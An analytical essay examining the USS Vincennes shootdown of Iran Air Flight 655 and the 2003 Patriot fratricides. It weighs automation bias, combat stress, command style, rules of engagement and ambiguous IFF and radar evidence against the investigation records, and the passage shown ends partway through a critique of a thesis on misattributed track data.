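# Explaining the USS Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns: automation bias, stress, command, rules of engagement, ambiguity and hindsight

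## The weapons, the incidents and the five explanations

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 that was approaching the ship over the Persian Gulf on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. All 290 people on board died. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries twice shot down friendly aircraft. Late on 22 March a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet. The Register (2004), a British technology news site, reported that the pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, counted a third Patriot fratricide (the military term for killing one's own or allied forces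 by mistake) in the same war, but in that case an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery.

In each shootdown, the people at the consoles thought they were facing an attack. The Vincennes crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The Patriot system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's emissions, and the Hornet as a ballistic missile. Investigators and scholars have explained these mistakes in five ways: too much trust in machines, the stress of combat, aggressive command, the rules of engagement, and ambiguous evidence. Which explanation fits depends a good deal on how the two weapons work and what each left for its operators to do.

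### From radar return to missile

The Vincennes carried Aegis, the US Navy's combined radar, computer and missile system. When the radar detects an object, the computer opens a track, a numbered record of the object's position, course, speed and altitude. The crew monitors the tracks and fires the ship's weapons from the combat information center. In 1988 an operator who selected a track could read all its figures on a small display at his console. The four large screens in front of the captain showed each track's position and the label the crew had given it, but they could not show its altitude as it changed.

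The crew, not the system, decided what kind of aircraft a track was. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that this decision was "still a matter for human judgment". The investigation's timeline supports him. One operator entered the contact as "unknown, assumed enemy" when it crossed the coast, another announced over the ship's internal circuit that it was possibly an F-14, someone else put that label on the large screen, and the captain turned the firing key.

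Aegis can do more of this by itself if a crew lets it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, list settings in which it assigns identities by preset criteria, and one in which it fires at anything that meets them unless a person intervenes. They also write that Aegis identified the airliner as a civilian aircraft on the day of the shootdown. Crowe's description supports a weaker claim. The system displayed a climbing contact and a transponder code that airliners use, but someone still had to conclude that the contact was a civilian aircraft.

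Patriot, the Army's ground-based air and missile defence system, automates more of the reasoning. *FM 44-100-2*, a US Army manual, lists the radar set's functions as including detection, tracking, classification, identification and missile guidance. Classification sorts objects by kind (aircraft, ballistic missile, anti-radiation missile) and identification sorts them by side. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the computer recognises hostile missiles by their flight profile and other traits, including the lack of a reply to a radio query. Its programmers had based the criteria for anti-radiation missiles on the many types available worldwide, so they were very broad, and a Tornado starting its descent met them. A symbol for an incoming missile appeared on the crew's display, and they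 had about a minute to decide. The battery queried the track, got no answer, and fired.

Patriot has two modes for that last step. In semiautomatic mode, the computer identifies and ranks the threats and a person orders the launch; in automatic mode, the computer launches unless a person stops it. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 incidents the battery was in semiautomatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. So a person took part in the decision to fire aboard the Vincennes and in at least some of the Patriot cases. The larger difference was in who had identified the target, since sailors aboard the Vincennes called the aircraft an F-14, while a Patriot computer classified an aircraft as an anti-radiation missile.

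### What a transponder's answer is worth

Radar shows where an object is and how it moves, but not whose it is. Both weapons therefore use IFF (identification friend or foe), in which an aircraft's transponder answers a radio query with a code. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1993 report to the US Congress, *Who Goes There*, describes the exchange. The interrogator, whose antenna points the same way as the radar's, sends two pulses at 1.03 gigahertz, and the gap between them determines which reply the transponder gives. A five-microsecond gap requests Mode II, a military code, and an eight-microsecond gap requests Mode III, which military aircraft and airliners share. The transponder replies at 1.09 gigahertz with two framing pulses and, between them, twelve time slots that each hold a pulse or nothing. This allows 2¹² = 4,096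 codes, written as four digits from 0 to 7. Flight 655 sent 6760 from take-off until the missiles struck. Another civilian query, Mode C, makes the transponder report the aircraft's altitude.

Mode IV is encrypted. The query carries up to 32 pulses of coded data, and a friendly transponder ignores any query it cannot validate. Since an enemy would have to record or guess a valid reply, a correct reply is good evidence that the sender is friendly.

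An operator can infer much less from a missing reply. A transponder can lose power, an enemy can jam the signal, and pilots sometimes switch the transponder off for fear of revealing their position, as several told the Office of Technology Assessment they had done over Vietnam. The office concluded that this kind of query sorts targets into friends and unknowns. Identifying the foes among the unknowns takes other evidence. The British inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault that the crew didn't know about.

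How strongly a silent transponder suggests a missile also depends on how many friendly aircraft and missiles are in the sky. The Defense Science Board compared some 41,000 coalition sorties in Iraq with nine engagements of ballistic missiles. If, purely for illustration, the transponder had failed on one friendly flight in a hundred, there would have been 410 silent friendly flights and nine missiles, or about 45 to one. An object's flight profile can shift those odds a long way, but the identification then depends on the profile, so any error in the criteria for reading it matters more.

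An IFF reply can also mislead. Any aircraft can send Mode III, and the US Navy had seen Iranian military aircraft use every unencrypted mode. Iranian F-4s that threatened American ships on 18 April 1988 had sent no IFF signal. A reply may also come from a different aircraft than the one the operator is checking. The investigators thought this was probably why a Vincennes operator attached a military code to the airliner. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Department of Defense investigation, wrote that IFF codes "are not absolute determinators for engagement".

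### Five explanations and how to test them

Automation bias means relying on an automated system's output instead of checking other available evidence. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, where people fail to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, where they follow a machine's wrong direction. A shootdown would normally be an error of commission. For automation bias to explain it, the record should contain a wrong machine output, people who acted on it, and available contrary evidence that they had time to consult. The last condition matters because a crew that follows a false symbol with nothing to check it against has bad information, which is a different problem with a different remedy. If the crew rejected a correct machine output that deserved to be believed, the record points to the opposite fault, called algorithm aversion. Trusting a colleague's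 spoken report is neither, even if the colleague was working at a computer.

According to the stress explanation, people under fear, noise and overload misread what is in front of them or report it wrongly. When the recorded data from the Vincennes did not match what the crew remembered, Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. Drawing on their conclusions, he wrote that stress and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role". He also adopted their term scenario fulfilment, which means unconsciously reading new data to fit a situation one already expects. If the stress explanation is right, the crew's reports should differ from the instrument data in the direction of what they feared, the discrepancy should appear as the pressure rises, and people under less pressure should read the same data correctly. Errors the crew made while things were still calm would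 count against it, as would the same error by a crew under no threat. Showing that the crew were under stress is not enough, because crews who hold their fire in combat are also under stress.

The aggressive-command explanation places the cause earlier, in what the commander did before the aircraft appeared. Cox (2018), writing in *The Fog of War* as director of the US Navy's history office, reports that some officers believed Captain William Rogers of the Vincennes had got himself "into a jam of his own making". This explanation involves two separate charges. The first is that Rogers went looking for a fight, and so put his ship where an approaching aircraft would look like part of it. Evidence that he exceeded his orders, or that other captains nearby acted more cautiously, would support this. The second is that he fired when a more careful officer would have waited. Evidence that he skimped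 on warnings or dismissed doubts would support this. Repeated warnings and a delay in firing weaken the second charge but not the first. The explanation fits the Patriot shootdowns less well, because a crew defending a fixed position with a minute to decide has not manoeuvred itself into a confrontation. Applying it there would require signs that a commander pressed the crew to fire.

Rules of engagement are the orders that state when a force may open fire. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987, the United States revised its rules in the Gulf and stressed to commanders that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. If the rules explain a shootdown, we would expect to find that the crew followed them, that they allowed fire on evidence an innocent aircraft would also produce, and that another crew in the same position would probably have fired too. The explanation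 is weaker if the crew broke the rules, or if a second crew facing the same apparent threat under the same rules held fire. Official investigators found that the crews had complied with the rules in both the Vincennes and Tornado shootdowns, but they drew different lessons. Fogarty recommended no change to the rules. The Ministry of Defence summary calls the Patriot rules on anti-radiation missiles "not robust enough" to protect a friendly aircraft.

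Critics of the rules of engagement also need to show that a stricter rule would not have left ships open to a real attack. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that overly restrictive rules can lead to more deaths from enemy fire than they prevent from friendly fire. It is easy to write a rule that would have spared Flight 655, but harder to know how well ships could have defended themselves under it, and a single shootdown is not enough evidence to tell.

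The explanation from ambiguous evidence does not depend on human failing. A reading helps to tell an attacker from an airliner only if attackers produce it more often. A contact that takes off from an airfield used by both, flies towards the ship and does not answer the radio could be either. Crowe argued along these lines in the US Department of Defense report. Estimates of the background odds also depended on what one counted. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control centre in one week of July 1988, which makes an airliner the natural guess. But of the 150 challenges that American ships in the Gulf had issued over the previous month, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners.

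If ambiguity explains the shootdown, competent people who read every display correctly should still have disagreed about the contact or misidentified it. The explanation would be much weaker if even one reading distinguished an airliner from a fighter and the crew could have seen it in time. Cox reports that the captain of the frigate USS Sides, which tracked the same aircraft, judged it an airliner. The comparison is only partial, because the Sides was some 18 miles away and was not fighting the Iranian gunboats.

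### Contributing causes and necessary ones

These explanations can all be partly true of one event. Stress can deepen a crew's reliance on a machine, and a permissive rule matters more under an eager captain. The Office of Technology Assessment found that fratricide was usually the last link in a chain of mistakes. Calling something a "cause" of a shootdown can mean that it contributed, by making the shootdown more likely, or that the shootdown would not have happened without it, which is a much stronger claim.

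The Ministry of Defence summary uses "contributory factor" both for a necessary condition of the accident and for a factor that only made it more likely. It lists the Tornado's missing IFF reply as a contributory factor, yet states that a Mode IV reply would have prevented the engagement, which makes the missing reply a necessary condition. It gives the same label to the battery's lack of codes for Mode I, a simpler military mode that all coalition aircraft used, but states only that this lack increased the probability of the accident.

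Two senior officers disagreed about how much one mistake on the Vincennes mattered. Crewmen reported that the airliner was descending when it was climbing. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, wrote in his endorsement of the US Department of Defense investigation that the last such report "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely that this report alone would have decided the matter. He thought the same of the F-14 label, because without it the contact would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, correcting any one error might not have changed the outcome.

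A factor can also be necessary for an outcome without being a good explanation of it. Flight 655 left 27 minutes late. If it had left on time, it would probably have passed before the Vincennes opened fire on the gunboats, but nobody cites the delay to explain why 290 people died.

The officers and boards who made these judgements all knew the outcome, which exposed them to hindsight bias and outcome bias. Hindsight bias leads people who know an outcome to overestimate how foreseeable it was, and outcome bias leads them to rate the same decision worse when it turns out badly. Psychologists have produced both in experiments, and either could make a crew's error look more obvious or less excusable than it was at the time.

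## USS Vincennes: the seven minutes and the finding of stress

Rear Admiral Fogarty signed his report on 28 July 1988, twenty-five days after the shootdown. Aegis had stored the position, speed, altitude and IFF replies of every track on magnetic tape, along with the buttons that most of the operators pressed, and other recorders had taped the ship's radio circuits. But Roberts (1992) points out in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* that nobody recorded the internal voice circuits the crew used to speak to each other. The investigators also couldn't recover what the captain and his two senior officers had called up on their own consoles. Fogarty therefore had to rely on the crew's memories of what people in the combat information center told each other and what the senior officers looked at.

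### From take-off to the missiles

Captain Rogers had stationed an experienced senior air-warfare officer at his left to monitor air contacts for him. *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, in the Los Angeles Times, named him as Lieutenant Commander Scott Lustig. A less experienced officer, the air-warfare coordinator, worked the console that controlled the missiles. Two petty officers supplied most of the information about contacts. The identification supervisor queried contacts by IFF, and the tactical information coordinator announced changes over an internal circuit.

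The Vincennes had never been in combat before that morning. It opened fire on the Iranian gunboats at 0643 GMT (1013 in Iran). At 0647 its radar detected Flight 655 over the runway at Bandar Abbas, 47 nautical miles away and 900 feet up. An operator entered it as "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders required for any track from Iran. Several of the crew remembered hearing at about this time that an F-14 had taken off, and they thought the report came from the ship's signals intelligence compartment. The man on duty there denied making it, but Fogarty thought he probably had.

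The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable. According to Cox, the crew found no matching flight, partly because the room was dark, the schedule crossed a time zone and the airliner was late. At 0648 the crew challenged another Iranian aircraft, a P-3 patrol plane 64 miles to the west, whose crew answered that they were on a search mission and would keep clear. Flight 655 got its first warning at 0649, on the military distress frequency. The task force had briefed arriving ships that airliners would not answer on that frequency. Warnings on the international distress frequency began a minute later.

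Flight 655 never replied to the warnings. Fogarty thought its pilot, busy with the climb and air traffic control, was probably not listening to the distress frequency. He also found the warnings ambiguous, because a pilot could not tell from them which aircraft the ship meant.

At about 0650 the identification supervisor announced a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The tapes show no such reply from Flight 655, and Fogarty concluded that the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The tactical information coordinator queried the contact again and got only Mode III, which airliners also send, but he still reported it as an F-14. Within the same minute Lustig radioed the task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that an F-14 was 32 miles away and closing.

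Also at 0650, a shell stuck in the forward gun. The officer directing the surface fight put the rudder hard over at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointing at the gunboats, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks and consoles. The crew could hear gunfire and were getting reports of bullets striking the hull, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

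At 0651 Lustig told Less that the Vincennes would fire when the aircraft reached 20 miles unless it turned away. Less agreed, but told him to warn it first. An officer behind Rogers had been watching the aircraft rise slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet. He jumped up and called "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial aircraft, to Rogers and Lustig. Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. The crew's broadcasts also showed that they had not settled what the aircraft was. One warning that minute addressed an "Iranian fighter", while another, on the international frequency, told the pilot that his identity was not known.

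When the aircraft was 20 miles away, at 0652, Rogers held his fire and had the ship's fire-control radar illuminate it. General Crist wrote in his endorsement that Rogers was waiting for some electronic emission that would confirm the contact was a fighter.

The operators then had trouble with their consoles. The missile system supervisor pressed a button more than twenty times to request radar guidance, but the system rejected the requests because the air-warfare coordinator had not completed the authorisation. The coordinator had started the sequence correctly, but when his console prompted him to select a weapon, he pressed "engage" or "assign" five times instead.

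Fogarty found that the ranges and altitudes reaching Rogers were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, at roughly 0653:45. The tactical information coordinator then began to report that it was descending, and Lustig passed this on to Rogers, but the tapes show the aircraft climbing through 12,000 feet. Rogers turned the firing key at 0654:05. Three seconds later the air-warfare coordinator found the right button, and the first missile left at 0654:22. It hit the airliner at 0654:43, eight miles from the ship and at 13,500 feet. The second missile hit a second later.

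Fogarty counted about three minutes and 40 seconds from when Rogers first learned of the aircraft as a possible threat to when he decided to fire. Crist thought the real decision took less than a minute, because Rogers was occupied with the gunboats and the jammed gun for most of that time.

### What the crew read and what they remembered

The taped radio warnings are the best record of what the crew could read from their displays at the time. Between 0649 and 0652, the crew gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet. The aircraft was climbing steadily, and the last three figures match the Aegis data. At 0654, while someone in the background called for a Standard missile, the sailor on the military frequency still correctly gave the speed as 385 knots.

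What the crew told investigators was quite different. The comparison below uses the US Department of Defense timeline.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the Aegis tapes | Altitude in the taped warnings | What crew members recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 miles | 7,000 ft | 7,000 ft | 8,000 to 9,000 ft; one man recalled a descent |
| 20 miles | 10,000 ft | 10,000 ft | 9,000 ft; two men recalled a descent |
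| 15 miles | 11,000 ft | None given | 11,000 ft, 7,800 ft and 7,700 ft |
| 10 miles, at launch | 12,950 ft | None given | 10,000 ft and 7,800 ft |
| 8 miles, at impact | 13,500 ft | None given | 7,800 ft and 7,000 ft |

At least one sailor's memory conflicted with his own recorded words. He said he gave the warnings on the military frequency, and he recalled the aircraft being at 12,000 feet when it was 25 miles away, then descending. But in the recorded warning on that frequency, made when the aircraft was at about that distance, the altitude given is 9,000 feet, which was correct.

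An altitude of 7,800 feet comes up repeatedly in the testimony, though no display could have shown it in the last minutes before the missiles struck. The aircraft passed through 7,800 feet as it fell, and Fogarty concluded that the air controllers' supervisor got the number then, some 33 seconds after impact. Another crewman remembered hearing it after the shot.

That evening the number went into the ship's written report to its superiors, which described an aircraft at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots. Admiral Crowe's first public account was similar, with the plane diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet. The Los Angeles Times later compared his account with Fogarty's findings in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Interviews aboard the Vincennes began only on 6 July, so the crew had had three days to talk and to hear the figures repeated.

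The crew also misremembered details that had no bearing on the threat. Several men recalled the airliner's transponder code as 6675, though it was 6760 throughout. Sailors on the frigate Sides, which was not in the gunfight, also got the code wrong. Fogarty attributed the Vincennes crew's wrong codes to "imperfect recall", but he attributed the wrong altitudes mainly to the crew's state of mind during the engagement.

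### The psychological finding

The psychiatrist and physiologist Fogarty consulted reached Bahrain only after the hearings had closed on 19 July. He asked them whether the situation had affected the crew's ability to perceive and relay the data in front of them. Based on their conclusions, he gave the opinion that task fixation, along with stress and distortion of data, may have been a major factor.

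Fogarty's account of the distortion centres on the tactical information coordinator. After the identification supervisor reported the Mode II code, he and the coordinator became convinced that the contact was an F-14. The coordinator then appears, in Fogarty's words, to have "distorted data flow in an unconscious attempt" to fit the evidence to what he already believed. This is the scenario fulfilment that the doctors described. The coordinator also thought the officer in charge of the air-warfare console was weak and inexperienced, so he took the lead, and everyone accepted his reports.

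According to Crist's endorsement, the coordinator testified that he used every gap on the circuit to remind the commanders of the aircraft, because he feared the gunboats would distract them. Towards the end he was reportedly yelling. Crist reasoned that the coordinator could not have been reading from his own display, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. Crist accepted the medical explanation that a person already sure of a threat may reject data that does not fit.

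Task fixation means concentrating so hard on one job that you neglect others. Fogarty did not say which crew members he meant. Rogers is the obvious candidate, since his display and attention stayed on the gunboats. But he had chosen to concentrate on what he took to be the nearest danger and had put an officer he trusted in charge of the air picture. Crist called any criticism of that choice a matter of judgement.

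Crist was harsher about Lustig, who told Rogers as a fact that the aircraft was descending and picking up speed. If Lustig had glanced at the console in front of him, he would have seen that it was not. He testified that he had been reacting to people he knew to be reliable, and that "data to me doesn't mean anything". The investigators could not extract the record of his console, so the finding that he did not look depends on what he and others told them.

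Psychologists who testified to the House Armed Services Committee that October thought such errors were predictable. Richard Nisbett told the committee that under stress "people may treat other people's judgments as fact" (Squires, 1988, *Peril for Pilots*), which describes Lustig well. Another witness, Richard Pew, said that people make more mistakes when they have to interrupt one task to start another, as the Vincennes crew had been doing that morning.

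Roberts objects that this testimony was not new evidence, because the psychologists had formed their view by reading Fogarty's report and the endorsements. In her account, a tentative explanation for a puzzling mismatch came to be treated as a finding. Congress then paid for research into decisions under stress, and the resulting studies cited the Vincennes as an example of the problem. While the report was still secret, the Los Angeles Times had already reported, in *Iran Air Incident*, that investigators blamed a case of the jitters.

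### Where the report of a descent came from

The doctors' inference is incomplete, because a man whose testimony differs from the tape may have misread his display at the time, or he may have read it correctly and misremembered it later. Only an error made at the time could have influenced Rogers. The history of the 7,800-foot figure makes it likely that much of the mismatch arose after the missiles hit.

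Faulty memory cannot fully explain the accounts of a descent, though. Rogers, Lustig and an operator whose console had no altitude display all recalled hearing of one before the launch, so somebody probably did report one. Fogarty suggested that the tactical information coordinator may have called out only the range, which his listeners took for altitude, or may have swapped the two figures as he read them.

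The numbers fit this suggestion closely. According to Crist, the coordinator reported the aircraft losing 1,000 feet per mile. A listener who mistook ranges of 11, 10 and 9 miles for altitudes in thousands of feet would have thought it was descending at exactly that rate. The coordinator remembered a steady 11,000 feet until the aircraft was 11 miles away, and then 10,000 feet at 10 miles. The internal circuit would have made the confusion easier, because so many stations had joined it that the crew had to keep switching to a second one, and operators did not always follow the standard procedures for speaking on it.

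Someone can make a swap of this kind without a preconceived scenario, although shouting into a crowded circuit makes it more likely. Expectation then affects how others hear the report. Listeners who already believed in an attacking F-14 had no reason to question a descent, whereas a crew expecting an airliner might have asked for the figure again. The stress account therefore explains why nobody caught the error better than it explains how the error began. Cox instead traces the report to a mix-up of track numbers that gave the crew the figures for a descending US Navy jet.

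Rogers rejected the stress finding. In his memoir, *Storm Center*, he quoted a Navy medical team that visited the ship and considered whether stress could have distorted what the crew saw. According to Roberts, the team called it "highly implausible" that five or more people, most with long experience of the equipment, would all misperceive their displays in the same way. She treats this as the verdict of the doctors Fogarty had consulted, which would mean they contradicted him.

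They may well have been different people. The team that Rogers quoted left the ship on 7 August, ten days after Fogarty signed his report, and Roberts describes its members as a psychiatrist and a psychologist. Fogarty had also recommended that the Navy offer the crew psychological help, which would explain a second visit. This team was judging whether the men were fit to keep serving, and its finding of no sign of mental illness has little bearing on whether healthy people misread a display for half a minute.

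Its argument about the five consoles is also weaker than it looks, because the five people shared a voice circuit on which one man was repeatedly announcing a descent. This made them more likely to make the same mistake than if they had judged independently. Crowe noted that it was unclear whether the others had reached their view on their own. They could also have picked up the same wrong number afterwards.

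### What stress leaves unexplained

Stress does not easily explain the Mode II report. The crew were already under fire when it was made, but the identification supervisor had a real reading on his equipment, two other operators said they saw it too, and the code matched what the crew had been told about Iranian F-14s. An unhurried operator with the same settings would have seen the same number. Stress may have had more to do with what happened next, when the second query returned only Mode III and the crew kept the F-14 label.

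Even there, expectation may have been enough without stress. The crew knew that Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas on 25 June, and they had been warned of a possible attack over the Fourth of July weekend. People can interpret new data to fit what they expect without being frightened or overloaded. Fogarty combined stress and scenario fulfilment in one explanation, and the record of this one event offers no way to separate their effects.

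The timing of the errors gives the stress account mixed support, because it fits the pressure of the firing deadline better than the shock of the gunfight. If noise and danger were distorting what the crew saw, the errors should have begun around 0650, when the gun jammed and the ship heeled over. But the altitudes in the warnings stayed correct for at least two more minutes. Fogarty placed the false reports of descent at the very end, as the deadline approached.

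The officer who called out "possible COMAIR" faced the same danger and noise as the others, but he read the altitude correctly. He was probably the man Rogers had posted at a worktable behind the consoles to log events, where he could see Lustig's display. If so, he had less to do than the people in front of him. His case suggests that workload mattered more than fear, though one correct reading at 0651 is weak evidence of how he would have done at 0654.

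Before the ship reached the Gulf, Rogers had rearranged the watch so that one officer, in this case Lustig, would oversee the air picture for the whole force, advise the captain on air threats and speak for the ship on the radio link to the task force commander. Fogarty found that combining these jobs reduced Lustig's ability to judge the contact for himself. The change also left the air-warfare coordinator working largely as a console operator. Crist thought that putting an inexperienced officer in that position had removed a second check on the reports, but he did not think Rogers could have foreseen this.

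Inexperience could also explain the wrong button presses, which look like the clearest sign of stress. The officer who made them had qualified for the post only through on-the-job training, so he might have hesitated over the sequence even on a quiet day. His errors played no part in the misidentification, because he was trying to carry out a decision that had already been made. If they had any effect, they delayed it.

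Fogarty found the crew adequately trained and, apart from the air-warfare coordinator, experienced and qualified for their posts. He thought Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and he found no negligence by anyone. He also judged that the ship had fought the gunboats effectively, so however stress affected the men tracking aircraft, it did not stop others in the same room from doing their jobs.

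### Did the altitude report decide the matter?

Crist and Crowe both accepted that the report of a descent was false. They disagreed over whether it changed anything, partly because they differed on its timing. Crist wrote that Lustig had described a rapidly descending aircraft during the final minute and forty seconds. If Crist meant that entire period, Rogers began hearing it when the aircraft was about 22 miles away. Crowe put the first such report only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision.

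The tactical information coordinator's testimony would shorten the time further. He remembered reporting a descent at 11 miles, possibly at ten, and at nine. On the tapes the aircraft is at 12 miles at 0654:00 and at ten miles at 0654:19, so it passed 11 miles at about 0654:10, some five seconds after Rogers had turned the key. The tapes give distances in whole miles, so the order of these two events is not certain. But if the coordinator remembered the distances correctly, his reports came too late to matter much.

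Crowe had other grounds for doubt. Rogers had announced his intention to fire, and received permission, before the descent report Crowe was considering. An aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet was still low enough to attack the ship. Rogers testified that the altitude was one piece of information among many. He also had little time left, because he wanted to fire before the aircraft came much closer than ten miles, and Iran's Maverick missiles could reach the ship from 13 miles.

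Crist gave more weight to the last reports Rogers received. When he listed what Rogers had been told as the aircraft came within ten miles, Crist introduced the falling altitude and rising speed with "most importantly". Rogers's conduct at 20 miles gives this view some support. He had permission to fire but let the aircraft pass that limit because he wanted confirmation, so he had not yet made up his mind. A report that the aircraft was climbing steadily through 12,000 feet would have been evidence against an attack.

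Fogarty's opinions tend to support this. He wrote that altitude was one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was not hostile, and he thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone. According to the Los Angeles Times, Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, told reporters that the crew's errors were not decisive, even taken together. That is hard to reconcile with Fogarty's opinion, because the Aegis data would have corrected both the Mode II report and the report of a descent.

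Crowe is right that the descent report did not start the engagement. A correct report might still have stopped it, but that depends on what Rogers heard in the last half minute, and nobody recorded the circuit.

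## USS Vincennes: what the equipment showed and whether the crew trusted it

Captain Rogers received reports that Flight 655 had sent a military IFF code and was descending. The Aegis tapes show that both reports were false. The code was probably a genuine reply from another aircraft, and the report of a descent may have come from an operator who correctly read the figures for an American jet more than a hundred miles away. If either explanation is right, the crew attributed accurate data to the wrong aircraft rather than distorting it, so fewer of their errors need to be explained by stress.

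### A reply from the wrong aircraft

The Vincennes queried aircraft by IFF both automatically and by hand. According to the US Department of Defense report, Aegis was set that morning to query each track five miles away or more once a minute in Modes I, II, III and C. It filed every reply under the track that had sent it. An operator could also send queries by hand from a separate box, the remote control indicator, which displayed the codes that came back but did not always tie them to a track.

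The box had a range gate, a setting that made it accept replies only from a chosen distance. When the identification supervisor selected the airliner's symbol, the aircraft was just leaving Bandar Abbas, so the gate was initially over the airfield, 47 miles from the ship. He kept the aircraft selected for almost 90 seconds, long enough for it to fly several miles. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the gate stayed over the airfield because operators had to move it by hand. The box was therefore picking up replies from the airfield while he believed he was querying the aircraft.

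The antenna's direction could not separate the two sources because the airliner was flying almost straight at the ship, on the same bearing as the airfield behind it. Normally a parked aircraft at that distance would be below the ship's horizon and out of reach of its signals. But that day the air near the surface was bending radio waves along the sea, an effect called ducting, and the ship's radar data showed that it was detecting objects at unusually long range. A military aircraft on the ground could therefore have answered in Mode II, and its code would have appeared on the supervisor's box.

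Fogarty said the reply might have come from an F-14, an F-4 or a C-130 transport at the base. He also noted that a C-130 took off as the ship fired its missiles, and that it was sending code 11 in Mode I, which an operator could confuse with 1100 in Mode II. For that C-130 to be the source, its transponder must have been on about four minutes before take-off. Technicians who checked the ship's IFF antenna that July also found that one of its 16 phase shifters had no power. The investigators thought the fault minor, but said it could let in an occasional stray reply from outside the main beam.

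Nobody has identified the aircraft that sent the code. General Crist called the ducting explanation plausible, and Admiral Crowe called it a possibility. The explanation is still well supported, because the tapes show how long the supervisor kept the track selected and because Aegis queried the airliner every minute and never received a Mode II reply from it. A parked aircraft could also have sent the wrong Mode III code, 6675, which the supervisor remembered seeing on the same box, though Fogarty attributed that memory to poor recall.

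One air controller remembered seeing the Mode II code on his main display, where only replies tied to a track could appear. The tapes do not show the code there. He had probably heard someone announce it or seen it on a box like the supervisor's.

### One track number, two aircraft

American and allied ships in the Gulf shared their tracks over a radio data link called Link 11, so that every ship could refer to an aircraft by the same number. Each ship had its own block of numbers to assign. At 0647 the Vincennes gave Flight 655 the number 4474. The frigate Sides had detected the same aircraft and reported it over the link as 4131. At 0648 Aegis correctly matched the two tracks, kept 4131 and sent the other ships an instruction to drop 4474. No alarm or message alerted the operators to the change.

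At 0651 the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the link and brought its own list of tracks. One of them, a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, had the number 4474, which had previously been the airliner's. Anyone aboard the Vincennes who typed in 4474 would now get the strike aircraft's figures.

At 0652 an operator did select track 4474, for five seconds. His display would have shown an aircraft 110 miles to the south-east, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Flight 655 was then between 20 and 25 miles to the north, flying at about 360 knots. Forty seconds later the system dropped track 4474.

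### Was the descending aircraft an American jet?

Captain Rogers used this coincidence to explain the false report of a descent. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, records his explanation from interviews and tests it against the published data. In Rogers's account, the second aircraft was an A-6 attack jet that was descending and accelerating as it reported in to a radar plane from the carrier USS Forrestal. When Flight 655 was about 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed the number on his keypad instead of selecting the symbol on his screen. He then reported an aircraft descending from 12,000 feet at 459 knots.

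Dotterway compared 15 readings from the Aegis data in Fogarty's report, 14 for the airliner and one for track 4474, with 18 recollections by 12 crew members. She mainly used the correlation coefficient, which is close to +1 or −1 when points lie near a straight line and close to 0 when they show no linear pattern. For the airliner alone, the correlation between altitude and distance was −0.997, which means it climbed almost perfectly steadily as it approached the ship. The recollections were much more scattered, with a correlation of −0.488 between altitude and time.

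She then removed seven recollections that were within 2,000 feet of the altitudes on the tapes, treating them as correct readings of the airliner, and two that fitted neither aircraft. For the remaining nine, the correlation between altitude and time strengthened to −0.842, and adding the reading for track 4474 strengthened it to −0.899. She concluded that the crew had probably been seeing the figures for the A-6, and that stress mattered less than the investigators had thought.

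The sorting weakens this conclusion. Removing every recollection that matched the airliner guarantees that the rest will not match it. The remaining recollections would trend downward if the men had watched a descending jet, but also if their errors had grown larger towards the end. The trend also depends heavily on one man's memory of 12,000 feet at 0652. The correlation among the other eight recollections is only about −0.46.

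Most of those eight recollections are also too late to have come from track 4474. Even if the operator selected it in the last second of 0652, the system had dropped it by about 0653:45. Six of the recollections are about 0654, when no aircraft on the ship's displays had that number. Several of them give altitudes of 7,000 to 7,800 feet, and a late memory of the falling wreck explains these figures more simply than a jet whose track had disappeared.

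The account of the man who recalled 12,000 feet supports the theory better. He remembered the aircraft being at that altitude when it was 25 miles away, then descending between 25 and 20 miles, and he said he had announced it on one of the internal circuits. The height and the time both fit track 4474. But his memory conflicts with his own taped warning, which gave the correct altitude at about that distance. He might have looked at both aircraft within a few seconds, but nothing in the record confirms it.

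The remembered speeds are the theory's best evidence. Two men recalled speeds of 445 and 450 knots, close to track 4474's 448 knots and far above the airliner's top speed of 385. No other contact in the published timeline was moving that fast. But the two memories may not be independent, because the ship's report that evening gave 445 knots and both men paired the speed with the suspect altitude of 7,800 feet.

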